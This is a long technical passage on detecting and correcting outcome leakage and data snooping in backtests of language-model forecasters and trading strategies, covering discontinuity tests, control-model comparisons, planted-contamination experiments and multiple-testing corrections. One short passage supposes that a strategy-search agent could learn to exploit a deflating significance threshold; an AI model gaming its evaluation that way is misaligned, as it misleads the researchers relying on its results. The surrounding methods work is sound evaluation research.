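*Regression discontinuity* looks for a sudden change at a known date. A model's knowledge of the world goes out of date gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the training cutoff. If the model's average error rises abruptly there, the abrupt part should be leakage:

jump = average loss just after the cutoff − average loss just before it

Suppose a model's Brier score rises steadily from 0.09 for questions that resolved three months before the cutoff to 0.12 for those that resolved the day before it. The score is 0.15 for questions that resolved the day after the cutoff, and it rises steadily to 0.18 over the next three months. The average is 0.105 before the cutoff and 0.165 after it, so the usual before-and-after comparison gives a gap of 0.06. The jump at the cutoff accounts for only 0.03 of that gap (0.15 − 0.12). The other 0.03 built up gradually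 and could be due to recency.

The jump measures leakage only for questions that resolved right before the cutoff, but a backtest may go back years. To estimate the average inflation over the whole backtest, an evaluator would have to extend the post-cutoff trend backwards and assume that the loss without leakage followed it. Zhang and Stadie tried this with scores on coding problems. The implied correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 percentage points, depending on the curve and period they used.

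The jump in score at the cutoff can be smaller than the true effect of leakage for two reasons. Coverage of the last events before the cutoff is thin, so the model may remember them less well than older ones. Also, some outcomes that become official after the cutoff are practically settled before it, as when polls make the winner of an election obvious. A change in the type or difficulty of the questions around the cutoff can make the jump either too large or too small.

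In their tests on forecasts, Zhang and Stadie compare the average over the 90 days before the cutoff with the average over the 90 days after it. In the example above, this would give the full 0.06, including the gradual part. For deployed models, they also subtract the change in comparison models, which removes the gradual part if those models share it.

### Subtracting a clean model's change

*Difference-in-differences* compares the model under test with a clean control on the same questions:

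inflation = (model's loss after − model's loss before) − (control's loss after − control's loss before)

Suppose the model's loss is 0.10 before its cutoff and 0.16 after it, and the control's is 0.14 and 0.17. The control couldn't have remembered any outcome, but its loss still rose by 0.03, so leakage isn't needed to explain that much of the model's 0.06 rise. The estimated inflation is the remainder, 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. Adding it to the model's backtest loss gives a *leakage-adjusted score* of 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. For a score where higher is better, such as accuracy, the evaluator subtracts the inflation instead.

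The control can be less accurate than the model, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But the two losses must be ones that would have changed by the same amount without leakage. A weak control that does not benefit from more recent knowledge might score 0.24 in both periods, and the estimate would double to 0.06. A control that can recall some of the outcomes, or whose knowledge becomes outdated faster than the model's, would hide leakage.

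It's hard to find a control that is both clean and well matched. A clean control needs a training cutoff before the first question resolved, so its knowledge is older than the tested model's on every question and may age differently. Evaluators can check whether the two models' trends match on questions whose answers neither could have seen, but not over the period when answers may have leaked to the tested model. If the match holds, the method estimates the average inflation over the whole period before the tested model's cutoff, which the jump alone can't do.

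Zhang and Stadie also describe a test based on paraphrases. The evaluator asks each question in several wordings, averages the forecasts and calculates

Cov(forecast, outcome − forecast).

Partial recall moves a forecast part of the way toward the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This raises forecasts for events that happened, leaving a positive error (outcome minus forecast), and lowers forecasts for events that didn't, leaving a negative one. The covariance between forecast and error is therefore positive. It is zero when recall is complete, because no error remains, and also for a calibrated forecaster with no recall.

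Overconfidence can make the covariance negative even when there is leakage, so the evaluator first has to correct the model's confidence on clean questions. When Zhang and Stadie tried the test on Qwen3.5, the result was significant with one correction method but not with another. They use the test only to detect leakage, because it doesn't measure how much the score rose.

### Planting a known number of copies

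Researchers can test whether contamination raises scores predictably by planting it themselves. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch on almost the same text, but added book passages, biographies and benchmark questions with their answers for one model in each pair. They randomly assigned how many times each item appeared, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. The insertions made up only 0.016% of the larger training text, which had 500 billion tokens.

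Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the published results on four benchmarks for the pair of models with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. They subtracted the clean model's accuracy from the contaminated model's. They then subtracted the same difference for items with no copies, to remove any general difference between the two models.

| Copies of each item | Gain in accuracy (points) |
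|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The gains from one and four copies are uncertain, because the clean model's accuracy varied by up to 5 points between the groups of items. But differences in difficulty that small can't explain gains of 20 to 40 points.

The same number of copies doesn't always raise a score by the same amount. Wei and colleagues found that a given number had less effect when the training text was larger, and that a model forgot items that appeared only in the first quarter of its training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested much smaller models on writing out solutions to mathematics problems, and their scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies of the test.

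Outcomes usually reach a model through many differently worded reports rather than exact copies. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased items. The models could still supply facts from paraphrased biographies, but they failed on exam questions they had seen only in paraphrase. News is probably closer to the biographies, since it also states facts about named people and events.

### Twins with and without the outcomes

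The Hubble benchmarks have no dates, so they can't show whether an estimator confuses leakage with recency. To test this, Zhang and Stadie made two versions of one base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. They trained both further on the same 95 million tokens of general text, mixed with artificial news articles, encyclopedia entries and analysts' notes about ForecastBench questions that had all resolved before a pretend cutoff of April 2026. These documents stated the outcomes for one version and were the same for the other except that the outcomes were removed.

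Zhang and Stadie dropped 115 questions that the base model already answered correctly with high confidence, which left 988. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies. The inflation is the clean twin's Brier score minus the leaked twin's. It was −0.003 with no copies, about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64, and it averaged 0.024 over all the questions.

Zhang and Stadie then analysed each twin as if they didn't know what was in its training text.

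| | Leaked twin | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary before-and-after gap | +0.053 | +0.001 |
| Jump within 90 days of the pretend cutoff | +0.052 | +0.012 |

The clean twin's jump was not significant, and neither was a jump of −0.014 at a placebo date 120 days earlier. So the estimator detected the planted leakage at the right date. But the ordinary gap separated the twins just as well, so this experiment doesn't show that the jump is the better test. The clean twin did learn legitimately from its scrubbed documents, since it beat the base model by 0.036 on their topics, but that learning produced no before-and-after gap, unlike the recency that made four clean flagship models fail the ordinary check.

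The jump was also about twice the average inflation, partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no" and the leaked twin became more inclined to answer "no" to everything. Its average probability of "yes" was 9 to 10 points lower than the clean twin's, even on questions with no documents. This bias did little harm to its score before the pretend cutoff, when only 17–18% of the questions resolved "yes". After the cutoff, 36% did, and the bias worsened the leaked twin's score by 0.028.

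The jump of 0.052 therefore combines better scores before the cutoff with worse scores after it. Zhang and Stadie attribute 0.025 to remembered outcomes, 0.015 to the change in this side effect and 0.012 to the clean twin's own jump, though none of the three is significant alone. Adding 0.052 to the leaked twin's backtest score would correct it by more than twice the right amount. Ordinary training text probably causes less of this problem because it doesn't repeat such a concentrated set of outcomes.

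### Where the partial-recall formula overshot

The twins also allow a test of the earlier formula, in which the inflation on a question is b0 w(2 − w), where b0 is the honest loss and w measures how far memory moves the forecast towards the outcome. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from the shift in the leaked twin's probabilities and got 0.33 with 16 copies and 0.42 with 64.

They sorted the questions into five equal groups by the clean twin's loss. The formula's prediction fell within the confidence interval for four of the groups with 16 copies and for three with 64 copies. With 64 copies, inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula clearly overestimated this last figure, because memory moved the forecasts in the hardest group less. Solving for w in each group gives about 0.5 for the three easiest groups and 0.16 for the hardest.

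Zhang and Stadie also split the questions into thirds, once by the clean twin's loss and once by how uncertain the human crowd had been beforehand. The predictions use the same w for every question, and all figures are for 64 copies.

| Third | Inflation, sorted by clean twin's loss | Predicted | Inflation, sorted by crowd's uncertainty | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
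| Middle | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Hardest | 0.112 | 0.185 | 0.053 | 0.127 |

Zhang and Stadie say that both splits support the same conclusion, but the splits agree only on the overshoot on the hardest questions. The split by the crowd's uncertainty gives no sign that leakage is concentrated on hard questions. With 16 copies, actual inflation in the most uncertain third was about zero (−0.001), compared with a predicted 0.125.

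Sorting questions by the clean twin's loss can exaggerate how concentrated the inflation is, because the inflation is calculated partly from that loss. If the clean twin happens to do badly on a question, the question counts as hard and the leaked twin seems to have gained a lot. Leakage may still help most on real surprises, but an evaluator can't find those by looking for questions that were uncertain in advance.

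### No clear jump in four flagship models

Nobody has a twin for a deployed model, so Zhang and Stadie first measured four models against MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoffs are in January 2026. These two may remember many of the outcomes, but their memory should extend past the cutoffs of the four tested models, so they shouldn't show a jump at those dates. A positive figure in the table suggests leakage.

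| Model | Cutoff | Jump | Smallest reliably detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is significant. The last column shows the size of jump that a conventional test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. The test would have had a good chance of detecting a jump as large as the leaked twin's (0.052) in GPT-5.5, but would more likely than not have missed it in the other three models.

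Zhang and Stadie also applied difference-in-differences to Qwen3.5-35B and four other models. Before looking at the results, they chose GPT-5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro as the control because its performance on clean questions was closer to Qwen's. The uncorrected gaps ran from +0.006 to +0.060. After they subtracted GPT-5's change, the estimates ran from −0.034 to +0.020, and none was significantly positive. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for Qwen rose from +0.020 to +0.055, as the theory predicts for a weak control, although neither figure is significant.

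These results are weaker evidence about leakage than they seem. Qwen's developer gives only a year, 2026, for its cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie split the questions at July 2025. The training text could contain outcomes from both sides of that date, and comparing the two sides would miss leakage that affected both equally.

GPT-5 may not be a good match for Qwen either. On recent questions that neither could have seen, Qwen's score relative to GPT-5's worsened by about 0.015 a month. The average dates on the two sides of the split are 9.5 months apart, so a steady trend of this size would have added about 0.14 to the estimate. Zhang and Stadie infer from the trend's direction that the true leakage was, if anything, lower than estimated. But subtracting 0.14 from the estimate of 0.020 would give a leakage of about −0.12, which is hard to believe. More likely, the trend was different in the earlier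 period, or it is too imprecise to extend that far.

### GPT-5.5 and the archived forecasts

ForecastBench archives forecasts that models submitted before the questions resolved, so these forecasts can't contain remembered outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with archived forecasts from two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) on the 60 questions from before its December 2025 cutoff than on the 339 from after it.

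The jump also appeared in other versions of the analysis. It was 0.087 with a 60-day window, 0.061 with a 120-day window and 0.086 with GPT-5 Mini as the only reference. It doesn't seem to come from GPT-5.5's knowledge gradually going out of date, because the model's advantage over the archived forecasts hardly changed in the months after the cutoff. Correcting for that slight trend lowers the jump only to 0.074.

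Other checks are less reassuring. The same method gave a significant jump of 0.030 at April 1, 2026, which is not a cutoff date for GPT-5.5. False jumps in related checks reached 0.048 in size, which is smaller than 0.078 but not negligible. Moving the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier should have left a jump of about 0.042, but the estimate was −0.017, though only 18 questions fell before that date.

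The interval around 0.078 may also be too narrow. Zhang and Stadie calculated it by resampling groups of questions that share a source and a month. With four sources and three months, the 60 early questions can form at most 12 groups, and intervals based on so few groups are often too narrow.

For the same model and date, the estimate was +0.034 when the comparison was with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference mainly to possible leakage in those two models. Their training text runs to January 2026, so it can include the same outcomes from before December 2025 as GPT-5.5's. If leakage had improved GPT-5.5's earlier scores by 0.08 and the comparison models' by 0.045, the comparison would show only 0.035. The archived forecasts have no such leakage to subtract. Comparing models from different companies also adds noise, so that test couldn't reliably detect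 an effect smaller than 0.053.

This explanation is plausible, and the two intervals overlap, so the results don't contradict each other. But the estimate from the archived comparison could also be too high. GPT-5.5 answered a new prompt, while the older models had answered the benchmark's own prompts months earlier. The effect of this difference would largely cancel out unless it changed around December. Zhang and Stadie checked this with DeepSeek-V3.1, for which they had both kinds of forecast, and found a jump of +0.031 at the same date. The jump wasn't significant, but its interval ran from −0.019 to +0.328, so the check can't rule out a problem with the method.

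Zhang and Stadie call the result a sign of leakage at GPT-5.5's cutoff but don't use it to adjust the model's score. Adding 0.078 to the score for the whole backtest would assume that a figure from the last three months before the cutoff was the average for every earlier period, and would repeat the overcorrection seen with the twins.

### A test on dated coding problems

Zhang and Stadie checked whether the method can find leakage in deployed models by using LiveCodeBench, a benchmark where earlier work had reported contamination. It consists of programming-contest problems with known release dates. The comparison models had cutoffs in 2025, after the dates under test. The score was the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

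GPT-4o's score fell 9.0 points more than the comparison models' scores at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Both extra drops were statistically significant, and neither model had a significant one at the other dates. Claude's result is weaker because it narrowly missed significance after Zhang and Stadie adjusted for problem difficulty.

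The method worked less well on four newer models with 2024 cutoffs. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 showed no jump. DeepSeek-V3's only significant jumps came two and three months before its stated cutoff. GPT-5 had a significant jump of −11.9 points, because the comparison models improved more than it did on later problems. Leakage that helps a model can't produce a negative jump, so the comparison models must have been a poor match for GPT-5. A mismatch in the other direction would have produced a positive jump that looked like leakage.

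The drop can also disappear when a language model rewords the questions, as it did for GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench in *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025). Rewording questions about news events from Wikipedia reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

There is some evidence that models recall less when a language model has written the questions. The same study estimated which training documents most influenced each answer from OLMo-2, whose training text is public. The source paper was the most influential document for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions that a language model had written from the same papers. The study covered only 40 papers, and the two kinds of question also differed in difficulty. Still, an estimate of how much leakage raised scores on one set of questions may not apply to another set about the same events.

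### Reading a null result

A null result is most informative with its confidence interval. Kimi K2.6's jump of +0.022 has an interval from −0.092 to +0.066. If the comparison models are suitable, this makes a jump above 0.066 unlikely, but it does not rule out one as large as the leaked twin's. GPT-5.4's interval has an upper limit of +0.007, which looks much more reassuring. But when Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.4 with archived forecasts, the estimate was +0.037 and the upper limit was +0.158.

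Even a narrow interval around zero describes only the net effect near the cutoff, where helpful and misleading leakage can cancel out. A model may also recall little about the last three months before its cutoff but a great deal about the years before that. A backtest on those earlier years could then give badly inflated scores, even with no jump at the cutoff.

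## How should a test allow for the many prompts, models and strategies tried?

A backtest score can be too high even when nothing has leaked, because researchers often try several versions of a test and report the best one. Suppose a model has no forecasting ability and a researcher tests it with 20 prompts, each of which has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one prompt looks significant is

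1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

A researcher who tries many prompts and reports only the best one presents its score as a one-in-twenty result, although the search was more likely than not to produce such a score. Economists call this practice *data snooping*.

### Correcting a list of p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Suppose a researcher compares five prompts with a simple baseline and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.300. Without a correction, four of the five results are significant at the 5% level.

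The *Bonferroni* correction divides 5% by the number of tests, here five, so a p-value must be at most 0.01 to pass, and only the smallest does. *Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure, and two pass here. Both methods keep the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm's method never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so it is usually the better choice.

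*False-discovery-rate control* is a looser standard that limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 version compares the k-th smallest p-value with a limit of 0.05 × k/5. The largest p-value that meets its limit passes, along with all the smaller ones, so three pass in this example. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

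| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 (pass) | 0.020 (pass) |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 (pass) |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Someone who wants to claim that one particular prompt works should use Holm's method. False-discovery-rate control suits someone who is screening hundreds of prompts and will use new data to retest those that pass.

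### The best of 100 strategies without skill

Trading studies have the same problem with the Sharpe ratio. The full definition uses returns in excess of a risk-free investment and scales the ratio to a year:

Sharpe ratio = (average excess return / standard deviation) × √(returns per year).

A strategy that earns an average of 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 1%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × √252, or about 0.8.

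Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how high the best Sharpe ratio should be when every strategy is worthless. Over one year, the measured ratio of a strategy without skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The expected best of N independent strategies is then approximately

K(N) = (1 − γ) Z(1 − 1/N) + γ Z(1 − 1/(Ne)),

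where Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For N = 100, the two Z values are 2.33 and 2.68, so

K(100) = 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53.

The best of 100 worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 after one year, and the best of ten should reach 1.57. In both cases, the selected strategy's expected ratio on new data is zero.

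A longer backtest helps because the best ratio expected by luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years. Over five years, the best of 100 versions should reach only about 1.1. Bailey and colleagues use this relationship to calculate a minimum backtest length. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent versions should expect at least one to reach a ratio of 1 or more by luck.

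### What finance does about it

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests whether the best of many models really beats a benchmark. The usual version works by resampling:

1. Calculate each model's average advantage over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Make an artificial history by drawing random blocks of days from the real one, with the same days for every model.
3. Recalculate each model's advantage and subtract its advantage in the real data, so that any remaining edge is luck. Note the largest.
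4. Repeat several hundred times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the lucky best at least matches the real best.

White applied this to 3,654 simple models of daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index from June 1991 to May 1994. The best model predicted the market's direction on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.0036. The reality check raised this to 0.204. Bonferroni would have raised it to 1, but many of the models made similar forecasts, so there were fewer independent chances for a good result by luck. The reality check preserves these similarities by using the same days for every model.

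Step 3 of White's reality check treats terrible models as if they were as good as the benchmark, so adding many of them can make the test miss a good one. Hansen's 2005 refinement scales each model's advantage by its variability and discounts models that did much worse than the benchmark. Romano and Wolf's 2005 extension can identify every model that beats the benchmark, while the reality check considers only the best model.

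A simpler approach is to require stronger results from every study. The course notes *Backtesting and Validation* cite Harvey, Liu and Zhu's finding that the usual threshold, a t-statistic of 2.0, is too lenient given how many return predictors researchers have published. They proposed 3.0 for new predictors. But a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for how many strategies a researcher tried. A t-statistic of 3.0 passes a Bonferroni correction for about 18 tests, and the best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies should exceed it. Harvey and Liu (2013) instead propose a "haircut", which reduces a reported Sharpe ratio to allow for multiple tests.

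The *deflated Sharpe ratio* also adapts to the search. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for selection and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The method sets a threshold,

SR₀ = √V × K(N),

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all N trials. It then calculates

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / s],

where SR is the winner's ratio per period, T is the number of returns, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s adjusts for lopsided or extreme returns. Researchers usually require a result of at least 0.95.

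A value of 0.86 means that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the threshold would score below the observed ratio 86% of the time. *Backtesting and Validation* misleadingly describes this number as a probability of genuine skill, but the probability that the winner has skill also depends on how common skill was among the strategies tried.

### A search by GPT-4.1

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) applied the method to strategies designed by a language model. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 trading strategies for large US stocks. The software automatically recorded every strategy it tested, for a total of 102 trials, including a few reference strategies. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks.

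The threshold after 102 trials was 1.21. With five years of data, the winning strategy beat the threshold by roughly (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07 standard errors, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, too low to pass. In the held-out years, 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% in total, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%.

Gençay also calculated the *probability of backtest overfitting*, another tool from Bailey and colleagues. The method divides the backtest into 16 blocks and goes through all 12,870 ways to choose eight of them. For each choice, it finds the strategy that did best on those eight blocks and ranks that strategy on the other eight. The probability is the share of choices in which the winning strategy ranks no better than the median on the other eight blocks.

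For GPT-4.1's search, the probability of overfitting was 0.01, but the winner's performance later collapsed. Most of the other strategies lost money, so the winner could keep its rank with almost no return. In a separate search on exchange-traded funds, the probability was 0.80, and that winner's Sharpe ratio did fall, from 0.37 to −0.23. A low probability of overfitting therefore shows that the winner is likely to keep outperforming the other strategies, which is of little use if those strategies are bad.

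### Counting trials with a language model

A trial is any version of the test whose result the researcher could have chosen to report. Suppose a researcher tries every combination of four prompts, three models, two temperatures, three date windows and five shares. If the headline result is the one from the best combination, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 360 trials. If the researcher decided beforehand that the headline result would be the average over all 360 combinations, there is only one trial.

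Repeated runs of the same set-up count as extra trials only if the researcher picks the best one. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers often run it several times to measure this noise.

Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audits 75 papers that test trading with language models. Of these, 23 report a trial count, but 13 of those counts cover only repeated runs, not the alternatives tried. Seven other papers report a result adjusted for multiple testing, so only 17 of the 75 disclose their search or correct for it. These figures are approximate because language models coded the papers, and two coders agreed on this field in 89% of a small sample. Zhang also sells research tools in this area.

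The median test in the audit lasted 12 months. Thirteen papers gave a Sharpe ratio for their method in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. By Bailey and colleagues' formula, the best of about 25 worthless strategies would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 in a one-year test. A reader who doesn't know the number of trials therefore can't rule out luck in those 13 results, though this doesn't show that they were luck, and some of the tests ran for longer than a year.

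An automated agent quickly increases the number of strategies tried. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, describes one system that accepts a strategy only if its t-statistic is at least 3.0. This threshold is stricter than usual, but it stays the same whether the agent has tried ten strategies or ten thousand.

### Trials that resemble each other

Most of these trials are correlated, because prompts with similar wording tend to produce similar forecasts and every strategy trades in the same market. In the searches that Gençay examined, 100 trials behaved like six to eight independent ones. The best of seven independent trials is expected to be about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100, so treating every trial as independent can make a test much too strict. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with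 principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns explain most of the variation. White's resampling needs no such estimate, but it requires the forecasts from every trial, including the failures, so researchers should save them all.

Similar trials can also make the deflated ratio too lenient. The threshold depends on the number of trials and how much their scores vary, and adding mediocre strategies reduces the variation. Suppose a search runs 50 trials, then adds 50 more that all score exactly the average. K(N) rises from 2.28 to 2.53, but the standard deviation of the scores falls by about 30%. The threshold therefore drops by 22%, and the existing best strategy may now pass without having improved.

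An agent that sees the threshold could learn to exploit this. To prevent that, Gençay proposes setting a minimum value for the variance and never letting the threshold fall. In 36 of the 37 searches that had to meet a threshold of this kind, the agent reported finding nothing reliable. In all 16 searches without one, it reported a strategy. The confidence interval for performance on held-out data included zero in every group, so the threshold changed what the agent reported but did not help it find anything better.

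### Fixing the plan in advance

The simplest way to avoid a correction is to choose one prompt, model, date window and measure of success before seeing any results. With a single trial, the deflated ratio's threshold is zero. A researcher who needs to tune the prompt can do so on one set of questions and run the final version once on another. If the researcher revises the prompt after seeing the results on the second set, the final test counts as another trial.

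Gençay wrote down the settings, measures and decision rules for the threshold experiment before running any searches. Zhang did the same for the audit and had to report that three of five predictions failed. One of these was that fewer than 10% of papers would report a trial count. Even on the strict reading, which excludes repeated runs, 23% did.

A written plan doesn't cover everything the researcher tried before writing it. If someone chose a prompt because it worked in an earlier project on the same data, that project's trials count too. The planned strategy can also be bad. Gençay tested a pre-specified trading signal on the exchange-traded funds, and it lost 13% over nine held-out years.

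### A remembered outcome survives the corrections

All these methods test whether the best result could be due to luck. They can't detect leakage, because its effect isn't due to luck. Gençay demonstrated this by giving a strategy the next day's returns. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the main period and 51.5 in the held-out period, and it passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test with a perfect 1.00.

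A Sharpe ratio of 34.7 is so extreme that an experienced reader would distrust it on sight, but weaker recall can also pass a correction for multiple testing. Suppose a model has no skill but remembers enough to predict the market's direction correctly on 60% of 500 days. That is about 4.5 standard errors above chance, and the p-value would be below 0.01 even after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 prompts. Held-out data would not expose the problem if the model's training text also covered that period.

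The threshold of the deflated Sharpe ratio can also fail to account for leakage. If recall raised the Sharpe ratio of every strategy in a search by 1, the variation between them would not change. The threshold would therefore stay the same, making it easier for every strategy to pass.

Choosing the best of many prompts probably makes leakage worse, although none of these studies tests this directly. Some prompts draw out more of what a model remembers than others. A researcher who picks the prompt with the best backtest will tend to pick one that draws out more recall, even unintentionally. The multiple-testing correction would then remove some of the luck but not the extra recall.

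A backtest therefore needs protection against both problems, and few have it. In 51 of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit, the test may overlap with the model's training text. Only one of those 51 had a test after the cutoff, a live test or a point-in-time model. Only five of the 75 combined a leakage control with a trial count and a deduction for trading costs. Even with these protections, results can depend on the software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every multiple-testing correction and still get a materially different Sharpe ratio from another backtesting program.

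### Can a model inherit other people's selection?

Even if a language model proposes only one trading strategy, that strategy may have been selected from thousands of trials that the researcher never sees. The model was trained on text about strategies that other people tested, and successful ones get far more coverage than failures. This is an inference, since none of these studies measures the effect, but the same thing happens with human researchers. White designed the reality check to cover other people's data snooping by letting researchers in different places add to a shared search. But a language model can't supply the results of all the failed strategies behind the text it was trained on.

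The dates determine whether this inflates a backtest. Suppose researchers discovered a strategy in data from 1965 to 1989 and published it in 1993. Selection would inflate a test on those same years, because the researchers chose the strategy for doing well then. It would not inflate a test on 2000–2020, and a forecaster in 2000 could legitimately have known about the strategy. But if the model learned from a 2021 article which strategies had worked since 2000, the test on 2000–2020 would have both selection bias and temporal leakage.

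In Gençay's system, GPT-4.1 can build strategies only from approved tools, none of which contains future prices, so Gençay calls look-ahead "inexpressible". The tools do prevent a strategy from using tomorrow's price, but GPT-4.1's training text runs well past 2021, so the model could still choose a type of strategy because that text reported that it did well in 2017–2021.

In five shorter repeats of the search, GPT-4.1 always settled on the same family of strategies, those that trade when prices become unusually volatile. Published successes of such strategies could explain this, but so could the shared data and the list of ideas that the system supplied. A researcher could test this by giving the same task to a point-in-time model trained on text up to 2016. If that model chose other strategies and they did worse in 2017–2021, hindsight would be a plausible explanation, but so would the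 weaker ability of a small model.

### Why leakage audits need correction and power

Audits for leakage are statistical tests too. If someone audits 20 models with no leakage at the 5% level, one should fail on average. Correcting for these false positives makes real leakage harder to find, so an audit also needs enough *power*, meaning a good chance of detecting an effect that exists.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether memory improved forecasts of US economic growth. Their system estimated growth in the current quarter from 11 monthly economic series, as published at the time, and a language model's reading of the latest Federal Reserve document. They compared each modern model with the version of ChronoGPT trained before the document appeared. The *premium* was the percentage by which the modern model reduced the root mean squared error of the forecasts.

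The test had 150 forecasts for 2012 to 2024 but only 50 outcomes, because the three forecasts for each quarter shared one outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues resampled whole quarters to calculate the test's power.

| | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Range of premiums | −0.9% to +3.4% | −4.2% to +0.9% |
| Smallest p-value after Holm's correction | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The test had an 80% chance of detecting a growth premium only if the premium was at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on which of eight models was used. All eight, including the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, could have known the outcomes. Every estimated premium was smaller. Even with the 8.8% threshold, detecting a premium of 3.4% would take nearly seven times as many quarters, or more than 80 years of data.

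The correction mattered for inflation. Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were 4.2% worse than the clean model's, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.022, so an auditor who looked only at that comparison might have concluded that later text harms forecasts. The correction also mattered for testing whether reading the documents helped at all. Qwen2.5-14B's growth error was 0.9% lower with the documents than with no text (uncorrected p = 0.047), but this was one of 26 such tests, and the corrected p-value was 1.00.

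The growth results also depended heavily on two unusual years. All eight premiums were negative without 2021, and they ranged from zero to +7.7% without 2020. The drop without 2021 probably occurred because the clean reference model performed poorly that year, not because the other models remembered the 2021 recovery. The 2011 version of ChronoGPT couldn't have known about the recovery, yet its premium also fell from +0.6% to −4.1% without 2021.

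The growth test is also limited because the forecasting system, even without a language model, did slightly worse than the average of past growth, which made it poorly suited to measuring whether memory helps. The system was much better at inflation, with an error less than half that of the corresponding average, and no premium appeared there either. The same models showed signs of memory when asked directly about past growth, so the results are consistent with models either not using their memory in these forecasts or gaining a few percent from it.

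Trading tests also have low statistical power. The t-statistic of a strategy is roughly its Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a respectable true ratio of 0.6 needs 11 years of data for an expected t-statistic of 2, and even then it would score below 2 about half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 22 years. The clean period after a new model's cutoff may last only a few months, so a trading test on that period will detect only extraordinary skill unless it can draw on many largely independent bets.

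An evaluator who wants to find no leakage could run many small, low-powered tests, correct heavily for multiple comparisons and report that nothing was significant. Audits should therefore report the uncorrected estimates with their confidence intervals, and the smallest effect the tests could reliably detect.

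## Can a model's activations reveal recall?

Most of the methods so far judge a model by its answers or by the probabilities it gives to words. Outside evaluators can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, but only if its weights are public. These numbers may differ between recalling an outcome and working out a forecast, even when the written answers look the same.

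### Layers, activations and probes

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2 7B. It then passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer calculates two updates and adds them to the list:

activation after layer l = activation after layer l − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update.

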